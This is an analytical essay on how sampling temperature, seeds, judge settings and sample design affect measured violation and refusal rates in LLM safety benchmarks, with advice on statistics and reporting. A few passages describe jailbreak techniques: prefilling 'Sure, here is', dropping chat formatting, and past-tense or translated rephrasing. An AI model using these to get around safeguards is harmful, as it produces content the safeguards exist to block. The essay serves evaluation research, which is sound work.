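The value of a temperature check depends on the claim it is meant to support. Kruthof's 76 runs per condition are enough to show that a 49-point effect of pressure doesn't depend on running Flash-Lite at temperature 1.0, but far too few to show that temperature has no effect on the model's violation rate. Narrowing the margin of error from 13 points to 5 would take about 500 independent runs at each temperature. Kruthof would also have needed more briefs, because more runs on the same 38 are weak evidence of how the model would behave on others.

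The choice of model matters as much as the number of runs. Kruthof and Soni each reran only one model, so their results are weak evidence about models with very different violation rates. A more demanding check would rerun the model that the main conclusion most depends on and one whose results are mixed under repeated sampling. It would also use a wide temperature gap because, by the odds formula, comparing T = 0 with T = 1.0 is more likely to reveal an effect than comparing 0.7 with 1.0.

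Prejzner's results show that a single seed can mislead. Someone who ran only seed 2 would have concluded that the 8-bit model passes five fewer of the 67 tasks when sampled at T = 0.7. With seed 1 alone, the drop would have appeared to be 46 tasks. The three runs average 35 passes, but none of them scored close to that. Reporting several seeds separately would show whether a model gets slightly worse in every run or fails badly in occasional ones.

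Researchers also have a reason to prefer checks that support their work. They usually add a check to answer an objection, and they choose the model, the temperature and which result to emphasise. If a check overturned the main result, they might rewrite the paper or not publish it, so the published checks probably make results look more stable than they are. Not every case here fits this pattern. NS and colleagues adopted T = 0.9 because of what their comparison found, and Prejzner reported the collapse. A reassuring result would be more convincing if researchers decided beforehand how large a change would count against their conclusion. It would also be more convincing if they published the outcome of each task at both temperatures, which would show whether a nearly unchanged average, like QwQ-32B's, hides many changes in both directions.

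## Why most evaluations use one temperature

Prasad and Pal write that safety evaluations usually treat temperature as a fixed implementation detail. Researchers do this to limit costs, to get repeatable results and, increasingly, because some models have a temperature that users can't change. Some researchers also rely on an earlier finding, from multiple-choice exams, that temperature hardly matters.

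### What papers report

Audits suggest that many papers on language models don't state a temperature. Of 85 software-engineering papers from 2024, 29 stated the temperature and 14 stated other settings such as top-p or top-k, according to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025). Reporting seems to be improving. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 31% of papers from 2023 and 58% of those from 2025 stated some generation settings. A third audit, *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), counted 131 reports of a temperature. Its percentages fit a total of 286 papers, so at most 46% stated one.

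*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that, of 36 studies that tested models on radiology questions or recommendations, ten repeated their queries and only two addressed temperature.

These figures count papers that state a temperature. A paper that compares temperatures would almost certainly state them, so at most 34% of the 85 software-engineering papers varied the temperature, and the true share is probably much lower. This supports the claim that the effect is under-studied only indirectly, because none of these audits is about rule-following or safety.

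Even papers that state their decoding method can omit other details about inference. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software bugs, half marks for disclosing inference settings. The SWE-bench paper says that all models used greedy decoding and wrote one patch per problem, but it doesn't name the engine that ran its open-weight model.

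### Settings in refusal benchmarks

Refusal benchmarks use very different temperatures. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 harmful requests, tested most of its 56 models at T = 0.7, with no truncation and one answer per request, to approximate everyday use. According to the paper, version 0.5 of the AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, used 0.01 to make responses less variable, while TrustLLM used 1 for text generation, partly to capture worst cases. The MLCommons team acknowledged that models might give more unsafe answers at a higher temperature.

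Evaluations that use the same benchmark can still use different temperatures. *SAFER* (2025), which proposes a safety-training method, used greedy decoding for its main results on HarmBench and other tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran HarmBench at T = 1.0 in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Two published HarmBench scores may therefore differ because of their decoding settings.

According to *SORRY-Bench*, researchers should ideally test models across a range of decoding settings, but its developers lacked the time and resources. They reran six models with greedy decoding instead. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

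| Model | T = 0.7 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% |

The developers conclude that greedy decoding has no significant impact on refusals. The averages are close, and neither setting was safer for every model. But treating the two runs as independent gives Vicuna's five-point change a margin of error of about six points, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of that size. The table also doesn't show how many requests switched between refusal and compliance.

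A test of one model over a wider range of temperatures suggests that the choice of temperature matters little up to T = 1.0 and a great deal above it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a version of OLMo-3-7B with top-p at 0.9. Up to T = 1.0, between 3.0% and 4.1% of the model's answers were unsafe on SORRY-Bench, and between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate, a later MLCommons benchmark. At T = 1.3, the rates rose to 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and 14.1% on AILuminate. Two greedy runs on SORRY-Bench gave 3.0% and 3.9%, so noise between runs could account for most of the variation below T = 1.0.

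Other test settings changed the *SORRY-Bench* results far more than greedy decoding did. Starting Llama-3-8B's answers with "Sure, here is" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 22% to 76%. Leaving out the formatting marks that Llama-2-7B expects around a prompt raised its share from 14% to 44%. A team that can do only a few extra runs might reasonably check such settings before temperature.

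### A borrowed null result

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including several refusal tests, to find out whether tests that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. They set the temperature to 1.0 throughout, citing earlier work that found temperature had no significant effect on problem solving.

In one study they cite, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), Renze and Guven gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a 100-question multiple-choice exam at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0, with ten attempts per question. GPT-3.5 also took a 1,000-question version. Accuracy didn't change significantly for any model. On the longer exam, the p-value was 0.403, meaning that differences at least as large would appear about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect. Above a temperature of 1.0,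 GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy on the shorter exam fell to zero at about 1.6.

This null result is weaker than it looks because the statistical test wasn't very sensitive. Renze and Guven used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the results at each temperature as independent groups. But the models answered the same questions at every temperature, so the test counted the large differences in difficulty between questions as noise. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly. Treating the groups as independent gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points on the difference between two temperatures with 100 questions, and 4 points with 1,000. Comparing the results question by question would be more precise.

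GPT-3.5's results did differ significantly between temperatures on two of the ten subjects, analytical reasoning for law school and SAT mathematics. At T = 0, it tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures its results were mixed. Accuracy on individual questions changed, but the average for each subject stayed about the same, as on the half-and-half test set. Of the nine models, Llama 2 7B came closest to a significant change (p = 0.072). It also broke the format rule in 39% of its answers.

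The result doesn't carry over to rule-following mainly because a multiple-choice grader checks only the final letter. A model can use any word in its reasoning, or make a mistake and correct it, and still get full marks. A search for a forbidden word covers the whole answer. In the earlier calculation for answers of different lengths, raising T from 0.7 to 1 increased the violation rate from 0.005% to 0.1% when one token counted, but from 3% to 39% when 500 tokens counted.

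The assumption that temperature matters little up to T = 1.0 is roughly right for average refusal rates in most models tested so far. It is wrong for some format rules, since Phi-4's format failures nearly tripled over the same range.

Format problems also affected Desai and colleagues' own results. They compared some of their scores with HELM's, an earlier benchmark collection that used T = 0 and included worked examples in its prompts. They acknowledge that using T = 1.0 without examples made the grader more likely to miss correct answers because of their format. They excluded four benchmarks because the rankings seemed to reflect format compliance rather than ability. Because the two studies differed in both temperature and prompting, the comparison doesn't show how much temperature contributed.

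They also give a better reason for choosing 1.0: some of OpenAI's models accept no other value, so a common temperature for all 53 models had to be 1.0. A fixed temperature is also less of a problem in a study of rankings than in a study of violation rates, because a change that affects every model equally leaves the ranking intact. A fixed temperature could still distort rankings if some models are more sensitive to temperature than others.

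### Reproducibility at T = 0

Researchers often choose T = 0 because they expect to get the same output every time. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hospital discharge summaries, ran each of 15 models once with greedy decoding. It reports no error bars, on the grounds that the outputs were deterministic, and describes single runs as standard practice.

Even if a model's outputs were repeatable, its score would have some uncertainty, because a different set of questions would produce a different score. The benchmark's 8,036 questions on medical content belong to only 967 conversations. If a model scored 80% and its answers within each conversation were all right or all wrong, the standard error of its score would be 1.3 percentage points.

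In practice, greedy outputs often differ between runs. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at T = 0 for its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

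A server that runs a language model processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many requests arrive at the same time. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one has the highest logit, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

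All 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A search for "Queens" in that sentence would match only the first version, even though both came from greedy decoding.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the order of addition independent of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. The inference engine SGLang has since added a deterministic mode that builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Researchers who run open-weight models can use such modes, but customers of a commercial API can't change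 how the provider's servers add numbers.

Different wording doesn't necessarily change the verdict. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench answers and 55% of the AILuminate answers were identical in the two greedy runs of OLMo-3-7B, but the unsafe rates differed by less than one percentage point. Individual results are less stable than averages, and Larsen found that some refusals also flipped at T = 0.

Setting the temperature to 0 usually reduces such flips but doesn't eliminate them. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental health patients, four models each produced 30 answers for each of 12 patient groups, both at the provider's default settings and at T = 0. The rate at which answers changed category fell from 31.7% at the default settings to 13.1% at T = 0. For GLM-4.7, one of the four, the drop was only 3.7 points and not statistically distinguishable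 from zero. The study also found that the answer at T = 0 wasn't at the centre of the distribution under default settings, so a result at T = 0 can be fairly repeatable without being typical of what users see.

### The judge's temperature

When a language model grades the answers, an evaluation has a second temperature, the grader's, which researchers can overlook. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its judge model, so the model ran at the provider's default of 1.0. On answers near the boundary between pass and fail, verdicts changed between identical runs. For some answers, disagreement over 20 runs reached about 50%, the same as a coin toss.

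Tamba then set the judge's temperature to 0, so that it could choose only the most likely token. This reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts. Because these answers were borderline, the 14 to 29% rate may not apply to all answers. The inconsistency still matters if a single pass or fail decides whether a company releases a model.

Noise in a judge's scores affects some measures more than others. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge model rate how sycophantic 30 answers were, five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1.0, while the correlation between the average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. But averaging five scores removes much of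 the noise, so a single score per answer at T = 1.0 would probably have ranked the answers less accurately.

Disagreement between repeated runs can also be informative. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of judge models, found that some judges changed their votes between runs at T = 0. A tiny numerical difference can change a vote only if the judge rates the two answers almost equally, so a changed vote may mean that the answers are about equally safe.

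### What a sweep costs

The number of answers in an evaluation is the product of four numbers:

answers = temperatures × samples × prompts × models

With one temperature and one sample per prompt, testing 56 models on SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts requires 24,640 answers. Using six temperatures with ten samples each would multiply that by 60, to 1,478,400. A judge model would have to grade every answer, so the cost of grading would also grow 60-fold.

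Even Renze and Guven, who were studying temperature, couldn't run their full design. It combined ten models, five prompting methods, ten exams of 100 questions, 16 temperatures and ten attempts, which would have produced 8 million answers. They ran a subset chosen to give the most information. From their description, the subset produced roughly 260,000 answers, about 3% of the full design.

The price of a run varies greatly between studies. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* reports the cost of rerunning five experiments through OpenAI's API. One run of a subset of a code-translation experiment cost about $30, while 30 runs of each of the other experiments cost $30 to $40, or a little over $1 per run. At those prices, a sweep of 60 runs would cost about $1,800 for the code-translation subset and $60 to $80 for each of the others.

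Cost explains why researchers don't test every model at several temperatures, but it is a weaker reason for not testing any that way. Testing only two models on SORRY-Bench, with ten samples per prompt at each of six temperatures, would take 52,800 answers, just over twice as many as the original evaluation.

### Models without a temperature setting

Outside researchers can't vary the temperature of some commercial models. Desai and colleagues note that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 reasoning models accept only the default of 1.0. *EHRNote-ChatQA* reports that the temperature couldn't be set for GPT-5.4, and Tamba reports that Anthropic has deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

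Some APIs accept a temperature setting but ignore it, which is harder to notice than an API rejecting the setting. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1's online API did this in 2025. *AIDABench* (2026), a test of data analysis, lists the reasoning mode of DeepSeek V3.2 as another case. Testing such a model at several temperatures would show no effect, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that temperature doesn't matter. Answers that vary as much at a supposed temperature of 0 as at 1.0 would be a warning sign. An ignored setting could explain GLM-4.7's small change at T = 0 in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, but so could near-ties between categories.

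If users can't set a model's temperature, the provider chooses it and may change it without telling them. Researchers can still measure how often such a model breaks a rule and how much its results vary, but they can't tell how much of that variation comes from temperature, truncation or differences in batch size. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, for example, Dai and Fan (2026) tested how many identical items a model can count, and repeated part of the test five times on nine models without temperature control. The length at which a model lost count had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6%.

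If users can't change a model's temperature, only its provider can test how a different temperature would affect it. The evidence may therefore come increasingly from less capable models. Temperature sweeps of open-weight models are a poor substitute, because even models that share a base model can respond differently to temperature.

### When one temperature is enough

If everyone uses a model at the same temperature, testing at that temperature is enough to estimate how often users will see it break rules. A company that runs its customer-service assistant at T = 0.3 doesn't need to know how often it would break them at T = 1.2. Results at other temperatures might explain the failures, but they wouldn't change how many customers encounter them. The same is true of a commercial model whose temperature is fixed.

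*AIDABench* applies this idea when comparing models by running each one at the temperature its provider recommends. For example, it ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 1.0. A difference between their scores could come from either the model or the temperature. That is acceptable for comparing products as their providers recommend using them, but not for finding out which model follows instructions better under equal conditions.

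Researchers can't easily tell which temperature users get. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* examined whether summaries overstate scientific findings. To match the experience of ordinary users, the researchers collected most of their 4,900 summaries at T = 0.7 or through chat interfaces. They chose 0.7 because many people assume ChatGPT uses it, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure. Researchers who test through the chat interface don't have to guess the temperature, but they can't control or report it.

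People run open-weight models at different temperatures, because defaults vary between inference engines and anyone can change them. Someone seeking a harmful answer can also choose the temperature that works best. A test at one temperature is most convincing when a model's violation rate barely changes across the range, but establishing this requires testing at several temperatures. Aithos Foundation, which calls single-temperature safety tests misleading, reports that Claude and GPT models had violation rates near zero at every temperature it tried, so one temperature would have been enough for those models. Mistral's violation rate fell as the temperature rose, so a test at T = 0 alone would have overstated how often it breaks the rules at higher temperatures.

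An evaluation at one temperature may still need several samples per prompt. *SORRY-Bench* repeated its evaluation of 26 open-weight models three times at T = 0.7 and found little change in the average share of harmful requests answered. One run at that temperature was therefore enough to estimate each model's average, but not to identify which requests the model would sometimes answer.

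## How to report a result obtained at one temperature

A test at one temperature gives the violation rate of one model on one set of prompts, with one truncation rule and one way of grading. "The model breaks the rule 12% of the time" leaves out all of these conditions. Suppose the figure comes from 500 prompts that each forbid a word, with four answers per prompt. The data would support a narrower statement:

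"At T = 0.7, with top-p of 0.95 applied after temperature, the model used the forbidden word in 240 of 2,000 answers to 500 prompts (12%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 14%). Another 40 answers were unreadable."

This version includes no claim about T = 0 or T = 1.3. Where space is short, as in an abstract, readers can at least see from "12% at T = 0.7" that the rate applies to a particular temperature.

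### What to state

Another researcher would need the following details to repeat the test, and most of them can change the result.

| Detail | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, test date, precision of the parameters and the cache | A compressed cache can remove most refusals |
| Temperature | The value, and whether the researcher set it or left the default | Defaults differ between engines, and some APIs ignore the setting |
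| Truncation | Each sampler, its threshold, and whether it comes before or after temperature | The order can decide whether a forbidden word is possible at all |
| Token limit | The limit, and the share of answers that reached it | A cut-off answer may lack a required ending |
| Samples | Number of prompts, and answers per prompt | The two numbers affect precision differently |
| Seeds | Every seed, with separate results | One of Prejzner's three seeds collapsed and the others didn't |
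| Engine | Name, version, and any deterministic mode | Greedy answers can change with the load on the server |
| Judge | Model, instructions, temperature, and verdicts per answer | Verdicts can change between identical runs |
| Broken output | Definition, count, and whether the denominator includes it | The same outputs can give three different failure rates |

If a provider hides a setting, the entry should be "not disclosed", so that readers don't assume a default.

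Exact counts matter as much as the settings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) made a preliminary review of nine public documents about the safety of advanced models and found only one result that gave both the number of harmful outcomes and the number of trials.

Exact counts can mislead if they use different units, such as prompts and answers. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the developers had sampled five answers per prompt at T = 1, or 1,640 in all. If they counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, 1.2% is an any-of-5 rate, and the share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0.2% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640). A claim about deployment needs the share of harmful answers, because users receive individual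 answers.

### When no answer breaks the rule

A test without violations doesn't establish a violation rate of zero. If each answer breaks the rule with probability v, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violation in n answers is (1 − v)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 answers without a violation, the upper bound is about 3%. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, it is 0.57%. By the same formula, a tester needs 299 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation when the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

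Apart from numerical noise, 299 greedy runs of one prompt all give the same answer, so they count as a single observation. If greedy runs on 299 different prompts produce no violations, that result bounds the share of similar prompts whose greedy answer breaks the rule. It doesn't bound the violation rate at T = 1, because each of those prompts could still have a sizeable chance of producing a violation at that temperature.

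How strongly a clean result supports a claimed improvement depends on the rates being compared. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is good evidence for the claim. If the claimed fall is from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate.

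A single harmful answer among the 520 can even support the developer's claim. A rate of 1% would produce about five on average, so seeing only one favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of 1.5.

Comparing two rates takes far more data than bounding one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 independent prompts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. To test whether a lower temperature halves a 1% violation rate, a researcher would need about 3,700 answers at each temperature, or somewhat fewer if both temperatures use the same prompts.

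### Several answers to one prompt

Answers to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, so they carry less information than answers to different prompts. Let N be the total number of answers, m the number per prompt and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two answers to the same prompt. For estimating the average violation rate,

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Rana drew 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total. If the correlation were 0.5, the denominator would be 8.5, and the 40,000 answers would carry as much information as about 4,700 independent ones.

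The true correlation on the high-pressure prompts was probably higher. If the 14,448 answers to those 903 prompts had been independent, the 95% interval for their violation rate would have been about 1.6 percentage points wide. Rana's interval runs from 41% to 47%, almost as wide as it would be with only one answer per prompt.

For a fixed total number of answers, using more prompts therefore makes the average more precise than sampling more answers per prompt. With 2,000 answers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 2,000 with one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, 800 with four answers to each of 500, and 235 with 16 answers to each of 125. The interval of 10% to 14% in the opening example allows for this correlation. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would have given 11% to 13%.

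However, only repeated samples can show which prompts have mixed outcomes. Larsen recommends three samples per prompt. If a model breaks the rule 10% of the time on a given prompt, three samples would include at least one violation about 27% of the time.

A bootstrap gives a suitable interval without a separate estimate of the correlation:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
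2. Take all the answers to each drawn prompt and calculate the violation rate.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval.

To compare two temperatures, a researcher should repeatedly draw a sample of prompts, use the same sample for both temperatures, and calculate the difference in results for each draw. A difficult prompt then counts equally at both temperatures. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects six models, used this method with 489 groups of related questions and 10,000 draws.

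*MisleadQA* resampled whole groups because prompts can be related to each other too. For example, a test of forbidden words might fill in "The capital of ___ is" with 50 countries. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much such reuse makes confidence intervals less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of mathematics problems generated from templates. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. The last two columns show how often a 95% interval contained the model's score on the full collection.

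| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Interval assumes independence | Interval resamples templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the usual interval was wrong about half the time. Resampling templates helped, but ten are too few for it to work fully. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, the method failed every time when all the tasks in a test came from one project, because it had only one group to resample.

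Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of problems per template. When ρ is 0.74 and there are ten problems per template, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. This correction brought coverage on the tests with reused templates to between 93% and 98%.

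These experiments measured correct answers, and the correlation could be different for rule-breaking. But the problem affects some of the tests in earlier sections. RuLES has 1,695 test cases but only 14 scenarios, so it gives a much less precise estimate of how a model would handle new scenarios than 1,695 independent cases would.

### Estimating other temperatures from saved probabilities

If a tester saved the model's token probabilities, the existing answers can sometimes give an estimate for another temperature. The method, importance sampling, gives more weight to answers that would be more common at the new temperature. The weight of an answer is

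w = Π_t q_t(new) / q_t(old)

where q_t is the probability of the answer's token at step t under each temperature, and the product runs over all its tokens. The estimated violation rate is the total weight of the answers that break the rule, divided by the total weight of all answers. In the beach example, each "sea" sampled at T = 1 would count 5.9 times in an estimate for T = 2, each "bay" 1.3 times and each "horizon" 0.8 times.

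The calculation needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, not only the chosen one, because the sum in the softmax formula changes with temperature. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026), which combines samples from several temperatures, warns that leaving out a term like this sum biases the result.

Long answers are a more serious obstacle because the weight is a product over all tokens, so a few answers dominate the total as answers get longer. Suppose every step offers two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, and a researcher wants an estimate for T = 1.3. For answers of 10 tokens, 1,000 samples carry as much information as about 710 direct samples at T = 1.3. That number falls to 180 for 50 tokens, 34 for 100 tokens and one for 200 tokens. The decline is slower in text where most tokens are nearly certain,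 but the method is still risky for anything longer than a short answer.

Greedy runs can't be reweighted, because they contain only one answer per prompt and weights can't recover answers that were never sampled. Truncation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If top-p removed "sea" at T = 1, reweighting would give a violation rate of zero at T = 2 as well. Rana's samples, drawn with top-p at 0.9, therefore can't show what would happen without truncation. But answers sampled from the full vocabulary can be used to estimate a truncated setting, by giving zero weight to any answer that contains a removed token.

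For very short answers, a researcher may not need the probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes how to imitate a temperature of 1/n using only samples at T = 1. The researcher draws n samples and keeps the result only if all are identical. If the forbidden word has a 90% chance at T = 1 and the allowed word 10%, two samples will both be the forbidden word 81% of the time and both the allowed word 1% of the time. This matches the odds of 81 to 1 at T = 0.5.

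With long answers, two samples would almost never match. The method also applies temperature to the whole answer instead of token by token, which can give the wrong violation rate, as in the earlier example with "The waves" and "The sand".

### Three settings on part of the test set

When reweighting isn't possible, the smallest useful addition is to run part of the test with greedy decoding, at the default deployment temperature and at one higher temperature. The tester in the opening example could pick 200 of the 500 prompts at random. These prompts already have four answers each at T = 0.7. Adding two greedy answers and four answers at T = 1.0 per prompt would take 1,200 answers on top of the original 2,000.

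The two greedy runs identify the prompts where the most likely answer breaks the rule, and the differences between them show how much variation comes from numerical noise. The default setting gives the rate that users see. The higher temperature shows whether that rate would change if someone raised the setting. If the default is already 1.0, the higher value could be 1.3, but the tester has to watch for broken output.

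The tester should also report results separately for the prompts that pass under greedy decoding and the prompts that fail, because opposite changes in the two groups can cancel out in the average.

With 200 prompts, the comparison would detect only fairly large changes. If the difference between a prompt's violation rates at T = 0.7 and T = 1.0 has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across prompts, the margin of error on the average difference is about 4 points.

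Before seeing any results, the tester should choose and write down the subset, the higher temperature, how to treat broken output, and the size of change that would matter. For example, the tester might decide to publish a separate rate for each temperature in the abstract if the rates differ by more than 5 points. Truncation should stay the same at both sampled temperatures, because otherwise a difference could come from either temperature or truncation.

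*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with two temperature settings. Its benchmark measures cultural values, not rule-following. It has 225 scenarios in which a model must choose between two defensible actions. Twenty models answered every scenario at least 30 times at T = 0. Eleven of them also answered the same scenarios at the temperature their developers recommend.

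None of the eleven models showed a statistically significant change on either of the benchmark's two value scales, and the order of the models stayed almost the same. This kind of check would strengthen a result from a single temperature. Didenko and colleagues also counted refusals and unreadable answers separately. However, they note that detecting a three-point difference typically takes about 1,000 scenarios, so the test could have missed small changes. The main text doesn't list the recommended temperatures, so a reader can't tell from it how far each model's temperature was from T = 0. Temperature also has far fewer chances to change the outcome in a choice between two options than in a long answer.

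*GYROval* also shows why repeated answers need care. At T = 0, each model gave at least 6,338 usable answers, but the effective sample size was typically about 227, roughly the number of scenarios. When Didenko and colleagues compared English and Russian versions of the questions, they found 11 significant differences out of 22 if they treated every answer as independent, even after correcting for multiple tests, but none if they treated each scenario as one observation.

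### Whether more temperatures are worth the cost

The 2026 experiments by Orly and colleagues suggest that using many temperatures does little to help find a rare outcome. They studied pass@K, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in K attempts, which is calculated in the same way as the any-of-k rate but with correct answers in place of violations. They compared the best division of the K attempts among different temperatures with using one temperature throughout.

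The best mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K. But choosing a single temperature to suit each K removed most of that advantage. Spreading the attempts evenly over the whole temperature range did slightly worse than a well-chosen single temperature.

Mixing temperatures helps little, as a simple example shows. Suppose one prompt produces a violation 10% of the time at a low temperature and almost never at a high one, while a second prompt does the reverse. With ten attempts per prompt, split evenly between the two temperatures, a tester has a 41% chance of finding a violation on each prompt. If both prompts produce violations 6% of the time at a temperature in between, ten attempts there give a 46% chance. At 4%, the chance would be only 34%. Splitting the attempts is better only if the violation rate at the in-between temperature is less than about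 half the rate at each prompt's best temperature. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperatures for questions of similar difficulty usually overlapped enough to avoid such a large drop.

The number of attempts also determines which prompts most affect the result. Within ten attempts, prompts that nearly always produce a violation will do so at almost any temperature, and very safe prompts will rarely produce one at any temperature. Under their formula, the result for ten attempts depends mainly on prompts that produce a violation in about 2% to 27% of attempts.

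These findings give some support for spreading attempts evenly over a range of temperatures when looking for violations, though violation rates may respond to temperature differently from correct answers. Choosing the best single temperature requires a sweep on at least some prompts, so a tester who can't run one could use this design instead. The resulting any-of-k rate, which counts a prompt if any of its k attempts breaks the rule, would help to find weaknesses, but it wouldn't be the violation rate at any single temperature a user might have set.

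Estimating how the violation rate changes with temperature requires measuring it at several temperatures. Measurements at three temperatures can show that the rate at T = 1.0 differs from the rate at T = 0.7, but they can't locate a peak or the start of a breakdown between two tested values.

### Conditions for a wider claim

A violation rate is evidence about a model's behaviour in use only if further assumptions hold. Kaur gives three conditions for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Passing must reflect a general property of the model, not a learned response to particular wordings.

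A larger sample satisfies only the first condition. Kaur examined the second by comparing the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

Kaur discusses the second condition only in terms of prompts, but it also applies to temperature. A clean result on one set of prompts places no limit on the harm rate for a different set unless something links the two. Likewise, a clean result at T = 0 places no limit on the rate at T = 1 without such a link. Measuring the rate at both temperatures on part of the test set could provide one.

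Testing more temperatures does little to address the third condition, because every run uses the same wording. A model that refuses a request at every temperature may still comply when the request is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

Kaur adds that a clean result is informative only if the test would have caught an unsafe model. Researchers can check this by running the same test on a model known to produce the harmful output. This check would expose a test ruined by broken output. Under the settings that made Llama produce gibberish in Howard and colleagues' pilot, even a model without safeguards would probably have produced almost no harmful answers, so a clean result would be uninformative.

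Kaur's proposed reporting template has 22 entries for each type of harm, but none for temperature or truncation. This omission is odd because Kaur points out in the same paper that changing the sampling protocol changes the measured harm rate without changing the model.

### Measures of stability

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a reporting standard in which software-engineering studies give a measure of stability alongside the average score and its confidence interval. The default measure is the standard deviation across repeated runs. In an invented example, two models solve 53% and 54% of problems on average, but the second model's score varies about twice as much from run to run. A company that needs predictable results would prefer the first model.

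One objection to stability measures is that they multiply the number of runs a test needs. Estimating any of them takes at least two runs, so measuring them at three temperatures takes at least six. Ortin addresses this with adaptive sampling, which starts with a few runs and continues until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

That can save money, but the stopping rule can end a test too early when violations are rare. With the method Ortin recommends for pass-or-fail results and a target width of 10 percentage points, a test takes about 380 runs if violations occur in half of them. If no violations occur, the test stops after 35 runs, when the true rate could still be almost 10%. Someone concerned about a 1% violation rate would have to choose a much smaller target width.

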